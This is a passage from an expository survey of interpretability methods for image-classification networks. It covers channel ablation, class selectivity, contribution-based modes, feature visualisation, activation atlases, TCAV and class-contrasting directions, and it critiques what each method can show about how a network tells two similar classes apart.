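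The middle column is balanced accuracy, which gives ski resorts and all other scenes equal weight. A network that never answered "ski resort" would score 50%, because it would be right about all of the other scenes and none of the ski resorts. If the network almost never mistakes another scene for a ski resort, 81.4% means that it recognises about 63% of ski resorts, and 53.5% means about 7%. So without those 20 channels it can barely recognise ski resorts, though its overall accuracy hardly changes because they are only one of 365 classes. With only those 20 channels, it can still recognise ski resorts but almost nothing else.

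The other scenes gave similar results. Removing the 20 most important channels for a class lowered accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

This is strong evidence that the network relies on a fairly small set of channels for each class, but weaker evidence about any particular pair of classes, because the test compares one class with 364 others at once. A channel that responds to snow helps separate a ski resort from a bedroom but may not help separate it from another snowy scene. To rank the channels for a pair, researchers would have to record how ablating each one changes the logit difference, as Visser and colleagues did with their concepts for beagles and foxhounds.

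Recording the logit difference would also show effects that don't change accuracy. Suppose two channels both respond to noodles and each adds 0.8 to the logit difference, while everything else adds −0.6. The total is +1.0 in favour of "wok". Removing either channel lowers the total to +0.2, so the label stays the same. Removing both lowers it to −0.6, and the label changes. A test that removes one channel at a time and counts only changed labels would miss both channels.

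The study comes closest to comparing two classes in its analysis of adversarial images. Bau and colleagues took a photograph that the network correctly labelled "ski resort" and computed an adversarial perturbation that changed the label to "bedroom". They then examined the four most important channels for each class. The channels for snow, mountains, houses and trees had become less active. Channels that normally respond to beds, people's heads and sofas had become more active in places where the photograph contained none of these things. Across 1,000 attacked images with various target classes, the channels that changed most were those the ablations had identified as important to the original or new class.

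So the attack seems to work through the same channels the network uses on ordinary photographs. This evidence is still only a correlation, since an attack also changes many other channels a little, and those changes might add up. Patching the original activations of the eight important channels back in would show whether they are enough to restore the label "ski resort".

### Units that prefer one class

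Ablating every channel for every class takes many runs of the network. A cheaper idea is to look for channels that respond mainly to one class and assume that they matter for it. The usual measure is the class selectivity index, which Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted from neuroscience:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}.$$

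A convolutional channel's selectivity index is $(\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max})/(\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max})$, calculated after averaging the channel's activations over all positions in each image. Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the channel's mean for the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its mean for all the other classes. The index is 0 if the channel responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one. A channel with a mean of 3 for woks and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5.

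Morcos and colleagues tested whether selective units matter more to the network. They set each unit to zero, measured how much the network's loss on test images increased, and compared this increase with the unit's selectivity. The rank correlation between the two was only 0.095 in a small network for handwritten digits. In an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, it was −0.428, so the more selective channels tended to matter less. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later ones showed no relationship. In a 50-layer residual network for ImageNet, removing selective channels did no more damage than removing unselective ones.

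They also found that on CIFAR-10, setting channels to their average activation (mean ablation) did significantly more damage than setting them to zero (zero ablation). One possible reason is that many channels are often at zero, so zero may be a more normal value for them than the average.

The finding seemed to contradict work that explained networks through single units. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied that Morcos and colleagues had averaged over too many classes. In an AlexNet trained on the same 365 kinds of scene, they removed a channel that responded to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on "youth hostel" and by 15 on "bedroom". Removing a channel that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on "waterfall" by 50 points, which by itself lowers the average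 over 365 classes by only 0.14 points.

Ablating more selective units tended to do more damage to the worst-affected class but, if anything, less damage overall, as Morcos and colleagues had found. Both results can be true partly because other classes often gained a little, which helps to keep the average steady. Zhou and colleagues picked out the worst-affected of 365 classes after each ablation, which tends to exaggerate the damage, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a drop of 50 points.

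Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, argued that ablating a unit after training can't show whether the network needed to learn selective units in the first place, because training adjusted the network with all its units present. Redundant units can also make an important property look unimportant. Instead of ablating units, Leavitt and Morcos added a term to the training loss that rewards or penalises the units' average selectivity, and trained 20 networks at each setting.

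In a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, lowering the average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised test accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. At a selectivity of 0.12, accuracy was about the same as in an ordinary network. Raising selectivity lowered accuracy even at the weakest setting tested, and a strong setting reduced it to about 25%. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity by a factor of 2.5 did not lower accuracy, and reducing it by a factor of 20 lowered accuracy by only about 2 points.

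The penalty could have moved the selectivity from single units to combinations of units. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the weighted combination of units with the highest selectivity. The maximum they found fell as the penalty grew, so the selectivity had not simply moved. But this maximum hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers, where the network has to put its information into a form that the final linear layer can use.

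*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) concludes from this work that class selectivity in single neurons may be "a red herring" for understanding networks. That is a reasonable warning against assuming that selective units drive a network's decisions, but the selective units in an ordinary network may still affect them. Ablation is better suited to finding out what one existing network relies on than retraining, which shows what networks in general can do without.

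The importance of class-selective channels also depends on the layer. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) tracked selectivity as ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet. It rose sharply in all four main modules during the first epoch (one pass through the training images), then fell quickly in the first three but stayed high in the last. The researchers also removed growing numbers of channels. In the first three modules, removing the most selective channels first did less damage than removing random ones. In the last module it did more damage, at every stage of training. This fits with the ski-resort results, which also came from the end of a network, but is harder to reconcile with the finding of Morcos and colleagues that selectivity did not predict importance in later layers either. However, Morcos and colleagues removed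 one unit at a time, so redundancy may have hidden effects that appear when many selective units are removed together.

Ranadive and colleagues also penalised selectivity during training. Accuracy fell when the penalty applied from the start, but hardly changed when it began after five epochs. They suggest that selective units in the early and middle layers of a trained network are mostly left over from an earlier stage of training, when the network depended on them.

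The index is also a poor guide to a choice between two classes, because it compares the class with the highest mean activation with the average of all the others, and the rival class is only one of those. Consider a network with 1,000 classes and a channel that has a mean activation of 2 for woks, 2 for frying pans and 0 for everything else. Its selectivity is about 0.998, yet it is useless for telling a wok from a frying pan. Another channel has a mean of 1 for 500 classes, including woks, and 0 for the other 500, including frying pans. It separates the two classes well, but its selectivity is only about 0.33.

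### Grouping channels by their contributions

Selectivity describes a unit's activations, which may have little to do with its effect on the output. Ablating one unit at a time measures that effect but reveals little about which units work together. Joshua Melander and colleagues address both problems with a method called CODEC, described in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*. They compute every channel's contribution to the output for many images, then look for groups of channels that tend to contribute together.

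They start with Integrated Gradients, but instead of raising the hidden activations directly, they change the input from a baseline image to the actual photograph in ten steps. At each step, they multiply the change in a hidden activation by the gradient of the top logit with respect to that activation. The sum over the steps is the activation's contribution:

$$C_j \approx \sum_{s=1}^{10} \frac{\partial z_{\text{top}}}{\partial a_j}\Big|_{s}\,\big(a_j^{(s)} - a_j^{(s-1)}\big).$$

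Multiplying a unit's final activation by the final gradient can misstate its contribution, because the gradient can change as the activation rises. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the activation rises from 0 to 1 in the first step, where the gradient is 0.5, and from 1 to 3 in the second, where the gradient is 0.2. Adding the two steps gives a contribution of 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.9. Multiplying the final values gives only 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, which leaves out the activation's stronger effect in the first step.

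Next, they add up the contributions at all positions in each channel. If a channel adds 3 to the logit at one position and subtracts 2 at another, its net contribution is 1. This gives one number per channel for each image. For each ResNet-50 layer they studied, they put these numbers in a table covering every channel and all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Computing the contributions took about four hours on one graphics processor.

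The table showed that only a few channels mattered for each decision. At every layer, contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than activations were, and this concentration increased with depth. In early layers, channels with large positive contributions at some positions also tended to have large negative ones at others. This tendency weakened in deeper layers. A net contribution near zero may therefore hide larger opposing effects in an early channel than in a late one.

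To find groups, Melander and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder on the contributions. Researchers more often train such autoencoders on activations, to find what a layer represents. This one has an encoder that turns the list of contributions $c$ into a set of loadings $l$, and sets every loading below a threshold to zero. It then rebuilds the contributions as

$$\hat{c} = D\,l,$$

where each column of the dictionary $D$ is a "mode", a list of non-negative weights on the channels. Training minimises the squared difference between $c$ and $\hat{c}$. The standard dictionary has three times as many modes as the layer has channels, but the threshold ensures that only some of them are active for any image. On average, the modes accounted for about 85% of the variance in the contributions. A different random starting point gave nearly the same results, while a dictionary no larger than the number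 of channels gave less stable ones.

The autoencoder never receives the class labels, so Melander and colleagues could use them to check the modes it had found. They correlated each mode's loadings over the 50,000 images with membership in each class. Modes from contributions matched the ImageNet classes better than single channels did, and better than modes from activations, especially in the middle layers.

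They then tested whether the channels in these modes affect the network's decisions. For a given class, they took the mode that correlated best with it and either removed the mode's most heavily weighted channels or kept only those. For the "black widow" spider class, they removed 2% of the channels, chosen from the two best-correlated modes. Accuracy on black widows fell greatly, while accuracy on other classes changed little. When they kept only the selected channels, the network could accurately classify only black widows.

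They measured such effects across all 1,000 classes. Modes from contributions identified the important channels more reliably than modes from activations, so fewer channels had to be removed to eliminate a class completely. Ablation became much more effective between the sixth and seventh of the network's blocks. They also combined all the modes that correlated with dogs in general. When they removed those modes' channels from the later layers, the network could no longer classify dogs but classified other things about as well as before.

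These results support the claim that contributions are a better guide to the decision than activations. But the tests are less strict than Bau and colleagues' tests on ski resorts, which used one set of images to choose the channels and another to test them. Here, the ablation images apparently came from the same 50,000 that the researchers had used to find the modes.

The black-widow result also doesn't show how removing the channels affects similar spiders. In the wider tests, the researchers compared damage to the target class with damage to a class picked at random, and a random ImageNet class is usually nothing like a spider. If the selected channels respond to thin legs on a web, removing them would ruin accuracy on black widows and hardly affect teapots, but it might harm accuracy on other spiders just as much. The dog experiment shows that groups of channels can serve a whole family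 of classes.

CODEC's standard target, the top logit, has the same limitation. In the fictional network, the metal pan would rank first and the long handle would count slightly in favour of "wok", even though the handle favours "frying pan" when the two classes are compared.

Changing the target would not be enough by itself, because Melander and colleagues also set every negative channel contribution to zero before training the autoencoder. Their modes therefore describe only what supports the prediction. Applying this step to the logit difference in the fictional network would keep the noodles but remove the handle, which is the only evidence for the rival class. Melander and colleagues suggest that future work could include the negative contributions.

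They also applied CODEC to a vision transformer, ViT-B, where it was less effective than in ResNet-50 but still did better than activations. In the deeper half of the transformer, removing the features that modes from activations had linked to a class harmed other classes more than that class. This is an extreme case of a network representing a class in one place while relying on something else to choose it, and it may not happen in convolutional networks.

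Melander and colleagues tried one comparison on ResNet-50, using the highest logit minus the second highest as the target. The contributions were about as sparse as before, and the autoencoder accounted for more than 85% of their variance in each of the four layers analysed. They report no ablations for these modes, so we don't know whether removing one would change the prediction to the second-ranked class. The second-ranked class also varies from image to image. To find the channels that separate black widows from tarantulas, they would have to fix that pair in advance and keep the contributions of both signs.

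## What do the distinguishing units respond to?

Even a perfect ranking of the channels that separate black widows from tarantulas would not show what those channels respond to. Researchers can look at the photographs that activate each channel most, but photographs contain many things at once. If a channel is most active for photographs of dogs' faces, it may respond to the whole face or only to the eyes, and few photographs show one without the other.

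### Making an image for a unit

Feature visualisation creates a new image that activates the unit strongly, instead of searching for one among existing photographs. If $f(x)$ is the unit's activation for image $x$, the goal is

$$x^* = \arg\max_x f(x).$$

*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) describes how to look for such an image by gradient ascent. The network's weights stay fixed while the pixels change. A program starts from an image, usually random noise, calculates how the activation would change with each pixel, and moves all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it:

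$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. It repeats this many times. The search may stop at a local maximum, so a different starting image can lead to a different picture.

Without further constraints, the result is often a fine, noisy pattern that people can't interpret. *Probing the Probes* (2025) compares these patterns to the ones in adversarial examples. It uses a remedy that Chris Olah and colleagues introduced in 2017, which is to rotate, rescale or crop the image at random after each step. This removes patterns that work only when every pixel is in exactly the right place. The pictures become much easier to recognise, but they depend partly on the remedy, and the unit may also respond to patterns that the remedy removes.

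The same procedure works for a direction, a class's logit, or the difference between two logits. The choice of target matters because an image that raises the "wok" logit may raise another class's logit even more. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) made visualisations of ImageNet classes for a ResNet-50 and had the same network classify them. The network assigned only 21.3% of the images made with the 2017 method to the intended class, and 29.4% of those made with MACO, a later variant. The researchers attribute these low rates to irrelevant features in the images that favour other classes.

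### The activation atlas

A layer of InceptionV1 has hundreds of channels, and they rarely activate alone. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) therefore visualised combinations of channels that activate together in response to real photographs.

Carter and colleagues ran one million ImageNet training images through InceptionV1. For each image, they picked one position at random in a chosen layer and recorded the activations of all the channels there as a vector, a list of perhaps 512 numbers. They then used an algorithm called UMAP to lay the vectors out as points on a flat map, with similar vectors close together. Finally, they drew a grid over the map, averaged the vectors in each cell, and made a feature visualisation of each average.

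To visualise an average vector $v$, they looked for an image whose activation vector $h$ maximises

$$\frac{(h\cdot v)^{n+1}}{(\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert)^{n}}.$$

This is the dot product of $h$ and $v$ multiplied by the $n$th power of the cosine of the angle between them. The dot product alone can be high for large activations that point only roughly in the right direction, and the cosine factor lowers the value for those activations.

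The last step links each cell to the classes. For every recorded vector and every class $c$, they estimated the vector's effect on the logit as activation times gradient,

$$h\cdot\nabla_h z_c,$$

and averaged these estimates within each cell. At the last layer before the logits, this is the same calculation as multiplying activations by weights in the wok example. At earlier layers it is only a linear approximation. In the earliest ones the averages are small and the top classes fairly arbitrary, since a simple texture says little about the class without its surroundings.

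In a middle layer, the atlas has regions for animal heads, fur, legs on the ground, water, printed text, people and fruit. Carter and colleagues used a slightly later layer to see what supports "fireboat", and found windows, cranes and water. Windows supported "streetcar" even more strongly, so they count against "fireboat" in a choice between those two classes, although they are one of the main reasons for choosing it in general. In that choice, water favours "fireboat" and buildings favour "streetcar".

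The atlas can't show combinations of channels that are missing from the sampled photographs, and averaging can hide a feature if the grid cells are too large. The layout also depends on the settings of the mapping algorithm.

### Comparing two classes on the atlas

To compare two classes, Carter and colleagues kept the activations that contributed strongly to them and arranged the visualisations from left to right by the difference between the two attributions. Visualisations in the middle show activations that support both classes about equally, and those at either edge show activations that support one class much more than the other.

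In a comparison of "snorkel" and "scuba diver", clear tubes appeared on the snorkel side and something round, shiny and metallic appeared on the scuba side. The metallic activation also had a strong attribution to "steam locomotive". Carter and colleagues concluded that the network used its locomotive detectors to recognise air tanks. They call this a "multi-use" feature, which is close to what other researchers call polysemantic.

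In a comparison of "grey whale" with "great white shark", one activation on the shark side seemed to respond both to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth and to the red stitching on a baseball. When Carter and colleagues pasted a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the top class became "great white shark" if the baseball was small and "baseball" if it was larger.

It may seem odd that a baseball makes an image a shark before it makes it a baseball. A few invented logits show how that can happen. Suppose each step in the size of the ball adds 2 to the shark's logit and 4 to the baseball's, and leaves the whale's alone:

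| Size of baseball | Grey whale | Great white shark | Baseball | Top class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No baseball | 10 | 7 | 2 | Grey whale |
| 2 | 10 | 11 | 10 | Great white shark |
| 3 | 10 | 13 | 14 | Baseball |

The stitching supports "baseball" twice as strongly as "great white shark", but the shark's score starts much closer to the whale's. A feature can therefore determine which of two classes the network predicts even if its strongest effect is on a third.

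The third comparison, between "frying pan" and "wok", is the source of the noodles in the fictional network. On the wok side, the visualisations included something like noodles, with a strong attribution to "carbonara". Pasting noodles into a photograph of a frying pan lowered the original class's score less than the patches in the other examples did. Carter and colleagues think this makes sense because the noodle pictures lay nearer the middle of the arrangement. They suspect the training set contains more woks with noodles than frying pans with noodles.

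### Testing the patches

One photograph proves little, so Carter and colleagues also tested sets of ten patches, including the ones above, on 1,000 training images of the original class. The patches changed the prediction to the intended class in about 2 in 5 images. When the researchers chose the best of the four corners and the best patch size for each image, the rate rose to about 1 in 2. They also compared every patch with a patch of random noise, to check that the patches weren't just covering up evidence for the original class.

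Flipping 2 in 5 images to a class named in advance is a good result for patches that people thought of after looking at some pictures. It shows the atlas can suggest hypotheses that hold on many photographs. Part of the rise to 1 in 2 is expected, because each image gets more attempts.

Pasting a baseball into the photograph gives weaker evidence about the internal feature, because a baseball is also round, white and smooth. Any of these properties could favour "great white shark" without the unit that responds to stitching. Researchers could check this by pasting in the baseball and then resetting that unit's activation to its value in the original photograph. If the stitching explanation is right, much of the shift towards "great white shark" should disappear.

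Carter and colleagues are careful about how far their examples generalise. Not every pair of classes yields such a patch, not every picture in the atlas leads to an effective one, and they tested only one network. They chose the patches by hand and say that a different approach would probably work better for finding such patches systematically. (Later researchers have automated this kind of copy/paste test.)

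### Testing a concept someone has chosen

With an atlas, a person has to recognise what a picture shows. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) start instead from a concept a person already has in mind, such as stripes, and measure whether a class's score is sensitive to it. They call their method TCAV, for "testing with concept activation vectors".

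The researcher collects a set of photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, and records the network's activations for both at one layer. The researcher then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector $v_C$ is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped examples.

The sensitivity of class $k$ to concept $C$ in image $x$ is the rate at which the class's logit changes when the activations move slightly in that direction:

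$$S_{C,k}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon\to 0}\frac{z_k(h(x)+\epsilon v_C)-z_k(h(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla_h z_k\cdot v_C.$$

Here $h(x)$ is the layer's activation vector, and $v_C$ has length 1. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which the sensitivity is positive:

$$\text{TCAV}_{C,k} = \frac{|\{x\in X_k : S_{C,k}(x)>0\}|}{|X_k|},$$

where $X_k$ is the set of images of class $k$. If moving towards "striped" would raise the zebra logit in 90 of 100 zebra photographs, the score is 0.9.

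Any two sets of photographs produce a vector, even if the photographs within each set have nothing in common. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random photographs, and keep the concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In one layer of InceptionV1, the concept "dotted" scored high for "zebra", but the significance test filtered it out. Among the concepts that passed, "striped" was consistently the most important.

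They also propose relative vectors, which contrast two or more concepts. The comparison set for "striped" then contains photographs of dotted and meshed textures instead of random photographs. The classifier cannot succeed by detecting texture in general, so the vector should capture what is particular to stripes. For the noodle photograph, a researcher could contrast noodles with rice to see whether the noodles matter or whether any food in the pan would have the same effect.

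A relative vector contrasts concepts, though, and the formula still uses the logit of a single class. If each of the fictional network's three units is taken as the direction for its own concept, the sensitivities of "wok" are the weights 0.9 for noodles, 0.8 for a metal pan and 0.2 for a long handle. These are positive and the same for every photograph, so all three concepts get the top TCAV score of 1. The handle gets this score even though it favours "frying pan" over "wok".

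Replacing $z_k$ with the logit difference makes a sensitivity positive if the concept favours class $k$ and negative if it favours the rival. The sensitivities become 0.6 for the noodles, 0 for the metal pan and −0.7 for the handle. The score counts only positive sensitivities, so only the noodles keep a score of 1, and the other two concepts score 0. A researcher would have to look at the sensitivities themselves to tell a concept that favours neither class from one that favours the rival.

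The paper's medical example has the same gap. Kim and colleagues studied a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. The network often gave grade 2 to eyes that should have had grade 1. A type of aneurysm more typical of grade 2 also had a relatively high score for grade 1. The researchers regard the two findings as consistent. However, the aneurysms can explain the mistakes only if they raise the grade 2 logit more than the grade 1 logit, which the score doesn't show.

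The method did better in an experiment where the researchers had a good idea of the right answer. They trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written at the bottom, and varied how often the caption was a random word. To find out how much each network relied on the object, they tested it on photographs without captions. For cabs and cucumbers, the TCAV scores closely followed the results of this test. When 50 people judged from saliency maps whether the object or the caption mattered more, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

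TCAV can only test concepts that someone thinks of and can illustrate. And like Leino and colleagues' influence, it measures sensitivity, not contribution.

### A direction that separates two classes

*Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (Herdt and Otero Baguer, 2025) uses the two classes to define the direction, so nobody has to name a concept first. One example is "Alaskan Malamute" and "Siberian Husky", two sled dog breeds that look very similar.

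For each class, they take up to 60 validation images to which the network gives that label, whether or not the label is correct. At a chosen layer, they estimate how much each position contributes to the class's logit, and discard positions with less than a quarter of the highest contribution in the image. What remains is a list of activation vectors from the places that most support "Malamute", and another from the places that most support "Husky". They then train a linear classifier to tell the two lists apart. For an activation vector $h$, its output before the final sigmoid is

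$$s = w\cdot h + b,$$

where $w$ and $b$ are its weights and bias, and a positive $s$ means that the vector is more typical of Malamutes.

Next, they replace each activation vector with $\max(s,0)\,h$. This removes everything on the Husky side and gives the most weight to the vectors furthest on the Malamute side. They then use non-negative matrix factorisation to reduce the result to six components. To show what each component represents, the researchers find the small crops of validation images whose activations match it best.

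As a test, the researchers stitched together the best crop for each of the six components and gave the result to a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial perturbations. When they explained "Alaskan Malamute" on its own, the crops showed mostly noses, eyes and ears, much like the ones for "Siberian Husky". The network's average prediction for "Alaskan Malamute" on the stitched crops was only 0.14, below "Eskimo Dog" at 0.37 and "Siberian Husky" at 0.16. It rose to 0.50 with the crops from the contrast between the two breeds.

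So the contrast picked out better evidence for Malamutes, but some of it had little to do with dogs. Among the six components were grass, dogs' feet on grass, and what looked like the tops of people's heads. Herdt and Otero Baguer tested the last of these by pasting a person into the lower right corner of 60 photographs that the network had labelled "Siberian Husky":

| Change to the photographs | Average for Husky | Average for Malamute |
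|---|---|---|
| None | 0.377 | 0.203 |
| Person | 0.265 | 0.265 |
| Black patch | 0.342 | 0.189 |

Adding the person to the picture eliminated the Husky's lead of 0.174. The black patch reduced it only to 0.153, so covering part of the picture explains little of the change. However, the person was cropped from a photograph that the network had labelled "Alaskan Malamute", so the crop may have included something else that favours Malamutes. Using people cropped from several unrelated photographs would have been a better test.

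A direction can separate two classes without the network using it to choose between them, just as a probe can succeed on information the network doesn't rely on. Herdt and Otero Baguer tested this by taking images of one class and moving their activations along the separating direction $w$ towards the other class. They tried ten distances for each pair and reported the best result. In the ResNet-50 with adversarial training, the prediction switched to the intended class, with an average probability of at least 0.1, for 79.5% of randomly chosen pairs. In an ordinary ResNet-50, the same happened for only 34.3%.

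For about two thirds of the pairs in the ordinary network, then, the difference the classifier found between the classes was not enough to change the decision. Most random pairs of ImageNet classes are very different, so these figures don't show how well the method works for similar classes such as the two sled dogs.

The researchers also used the stitching test on explanations of single classes, taking crops only from images that the network had assigned to other classes. For "basketball", the crops came from photographs labelled as other objects, such as a balloon, a racket and a wooden spoon, and the network labelled the combined image "basketball". With an ordinary ResNet-50, this worked for 71% of the 1,000 classes when the explanation came from the last convolutional layer, and for 30% when it came from an earlier layer. Herdt and Otero Baguer recommend distrusting the explanation of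 any class that fails the test.

### Different paths through the network

All these methods rely on someone looking at pictures, and feature visualisations are the hardest pictures to check because they are unlike anything the network saw in training. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) shows that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualisations are misleading while its behaviour on ordinary photographs stays almost the same. Few people would expect a network from a public collection to have been altered this way, so it is more important to know how reliable visualisations are in unaltered networks.

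Their check assumes that a good visualisation of "cat" should activate much the same units as photographs of cats. Two photographs of cats never produce identical activations, so they measured two baselines at each layer. The first was how similar the activations are for two photographs of the same class, which is the most one could expect of a visualisation, and the second was the same measure for two photographs of different classes. They found that the network processes visualisations largely along different paths from natural images, and concluded that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images.

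Görgün and colleagues plotted the last hidden layer's activations for photographs and visualisations of five dog breeds. The photographs formed five separate clusters, but the visualisations from the 2017 method all fell on a single point, far from any photograph. A two-dimensional plot can distort distances, but this suggests that such visualisations may not show how a network tells one breed from another.

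Geirhos and colleagues' conclusion may be a little too strong. Two images could activate the same unit through different paths in the network and still share the property that the unit responds to, such as stripes. Given their result, though, researchers can't assume that the images share a property without testing for it.

### What a maximum can prove

Geirhos and colleagues also ask what a visualisation could prove even if the optimisation worked perfectly. They assume that a person knows which images activate a unit most and least, and the unit's activation for each. The person then has to predict the unit's activation for a new image exactly, approximately, or only as closer to the maximum or the minimum.

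Their theorems show that no prediction method can guarantee success at any of these tasks for neural networks in general, even if the person knows that training has fitted the network to data. Every unit has a counterpart with the same two extreme images that behaves so differently that the person may do no better than always guessing the midpoint. Knowing that the unit's response is convex or always rises with its inputs isn't enough either.

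Even linear units can be impossible to tell apart by their visualisations. Suppose an image has only two properties, the amount of noodles $n$ and the amount of metal $m$, each between 0 and 1. One unit computes $0.9n + 0.1m$ and another computes $0.1n + 0.9m$. Both reach their maximum of 1 for a metal pan full of noodles and their minimum of 0 when neither is present, so their visualisations are identical. But for a plate full of noodles with no metal, the first unit gives 0.9 and the second gives 0.1. Only the first would help much in telling a wok with noodles from an empty frying pan.

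Like the theorems on feature attribution, to which two of the same researchers contributed, these results are about what can be guaranteed. They don't show how often visualisations mislead people about the units of a real network, and they apply only to visualisations used on their own. Someone who also checked how strongly each unit activates for a plate of noodles could tell the two apart. Geirhos and colleagues say that visualisations are useful, and suggest designing networks whose structure makes visualisations more reliable.

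### What people learn from the pictures

Researchers can measure how much the pictures help in practice. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) showed people nine reference images for a channel of InceptionV1. The participants then saw two copies of a photograph that strongly activated the channel. Each copy had a square covering part of it, placed where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. The participants had to choose the copy that activated the channel more.

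Participants recruited online chose correctly 67% of the time with feature visualisations as references, and 60% of the time without any references. They probably did that well without references because people can often guess which part of a photograph is important. Natural photographs that strongly activated the channel helped just as much as the visualisations, as did a mixture of the two. Two of the researchers also took the test and got similar results, so lack of expertise doesn't seem to explain why the visualisations helped so little.

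*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), an earlier study from the same group, used a task that looks easier, in which people chose which of two different photographs activated a unit more. They chose correctly more often when guided by natural images than by feature visualisations. Together, the studies undermine the main argument for feature visualisation, that it isolates the cause of a unit's response when photographs can't.

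Those studies tested the 2017 method, and newer methods may do better. VITAL, a method by Görgün and colleagues, adjusts the image until the activations in several layers have about the same distribution as they do for real photographs, instead of seeking the highest activation. The photographs show either the class or whatever activates the chosen unit. For units inside the network, VITAL also gives more weight to the activations that affect the chosen unit, so that grass doesn't appear in the picture just because many animals stand on grass.

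The ResNet-50 assigned 99.9% of VITAL's class images to the intended class. CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, recognised 66.6% of them, compared with 69.1% of real photographs and 6.7% of images from the 2017 method. In a study, 58 people rated VITAL's images as a better match for class names and for photographs that activated a unit. They also described the images in words closer to the correct class.

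VITAL makes the pictures much more recognisable, but it starts from the statistics of real photographs, so their resemblance to photographs is less surprising. The more closely a visualisation has to match the photographs that activate a unit, the less it can add to what they show. The 58 participants compared VITAL only with other kinds of visualisation, so their ratings don't show whether it explains a unit better than the photographs do.

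Herdt and Otero Baguer give an example where synthetic images may have been more informative than crops of real ones. They studied a network that marks tumours in images of stained tissue. For several of its features, the best-matching crops showed islands of tumour cells. Synthetic images of the same features showed the edge of an island, each facing a particular direction, which the crops had not made apparent. However, they made these images with a generative network, and Görgün and colleagues warn that this leaves it unclear how much of an image comes from the generator. A simple way to test whether the features depend on direction would be to rotate the tissue images and measure whether each feature's activation falls.

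## Should the explanation be in neurons, directions or circuits?

A picture of what a unit responds to is more convincing when other kinds of evidence support it. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) presents such evidence for the curve detectors in InceptionV1. These channels, which this literature calls neurons, are in an early layer and respond to curved lines with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each detector responds to curves in one orientation, and the next detector responds to the same curve turned slightly further.

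### The case for single neurons

Feature visualisations of these neurons show curves, and so do the photographs that activate them most. Photographs that activate them moderately tend to show flawed curves or curves at a slightly wrong angle. Curves drawn at the expected orientations also activate the neurons, while straight lines and sharp corners have much less effect. When the researchers rotated a photograph, the activation of one neuron gradually fell and that of the next rose.

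The rest of the evidence comes from the weights. The weights leading into a curve detector amount to a recognisable procedure for finding curves, and the later neurons that use its output respond to shapes like circles and spirals. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues used what they had learned from InceptionV1 to set the weights of a small network by hand. Its curve neurons responded much like InceptionV1's across a range of radii and orientations.

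Together, these findings are strong evidence that some neurons have a meaning people can state, though Olah and colleagues acknowledge that a neuron could also have a rare second cause of activation. But a curve detector explains little about how a network chooses between two classes such as woks and frying pans, since both have curved rims. The neurons nearer the output matter more for that choice, and researchers understand fewer of them. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah estimated that his team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's 10,000 neurons quite well, with about 80% coverage in the early layers.

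### Neurons with several meanings

One of InceptionV1's later neurons responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues ruled out that it responds to a subtle property cats and cars share, because visualisations of the neuron show whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts separately.

A neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars complicates any comparison between the two classes. Suppose it fed straight into the logits, and its weight to "tabby cat" was 0.5 higher than its weight to "sports car". The front of a car would then push the decision towards "tabby cat", and other neurons would have to offset that push for the network to choose "sports car". An ablation would measure the push correctly, but anyone relying on the label "cat face" would not expect it from photographs of cars.

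The problem gets worse when researchers try to trace a computation from layer to layer. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections between meanings.

### Reading a circuit from its weights

Olah and colleagues define a circuit as a part of the network made up of features and the weights that connect them. The features can be single neurons or directions. In a convolutional layer, the connection between two neurons is a small grid of weights, one for each relative position. A positive weight means that activity at that position excites the later neuron, and a negative weight means that it inhibits it. Before the cut-off at zero, the later neuron's value at position $p$ is

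$$u(p) = b + \sum_k \sum_{\delta} W_k(\delta)\,a_k(p+\delta),$$

where $a_k$ is the activation of earlier neuron $k$, $\delta$ is an offset within the filter's window, and $b$ is a bias.

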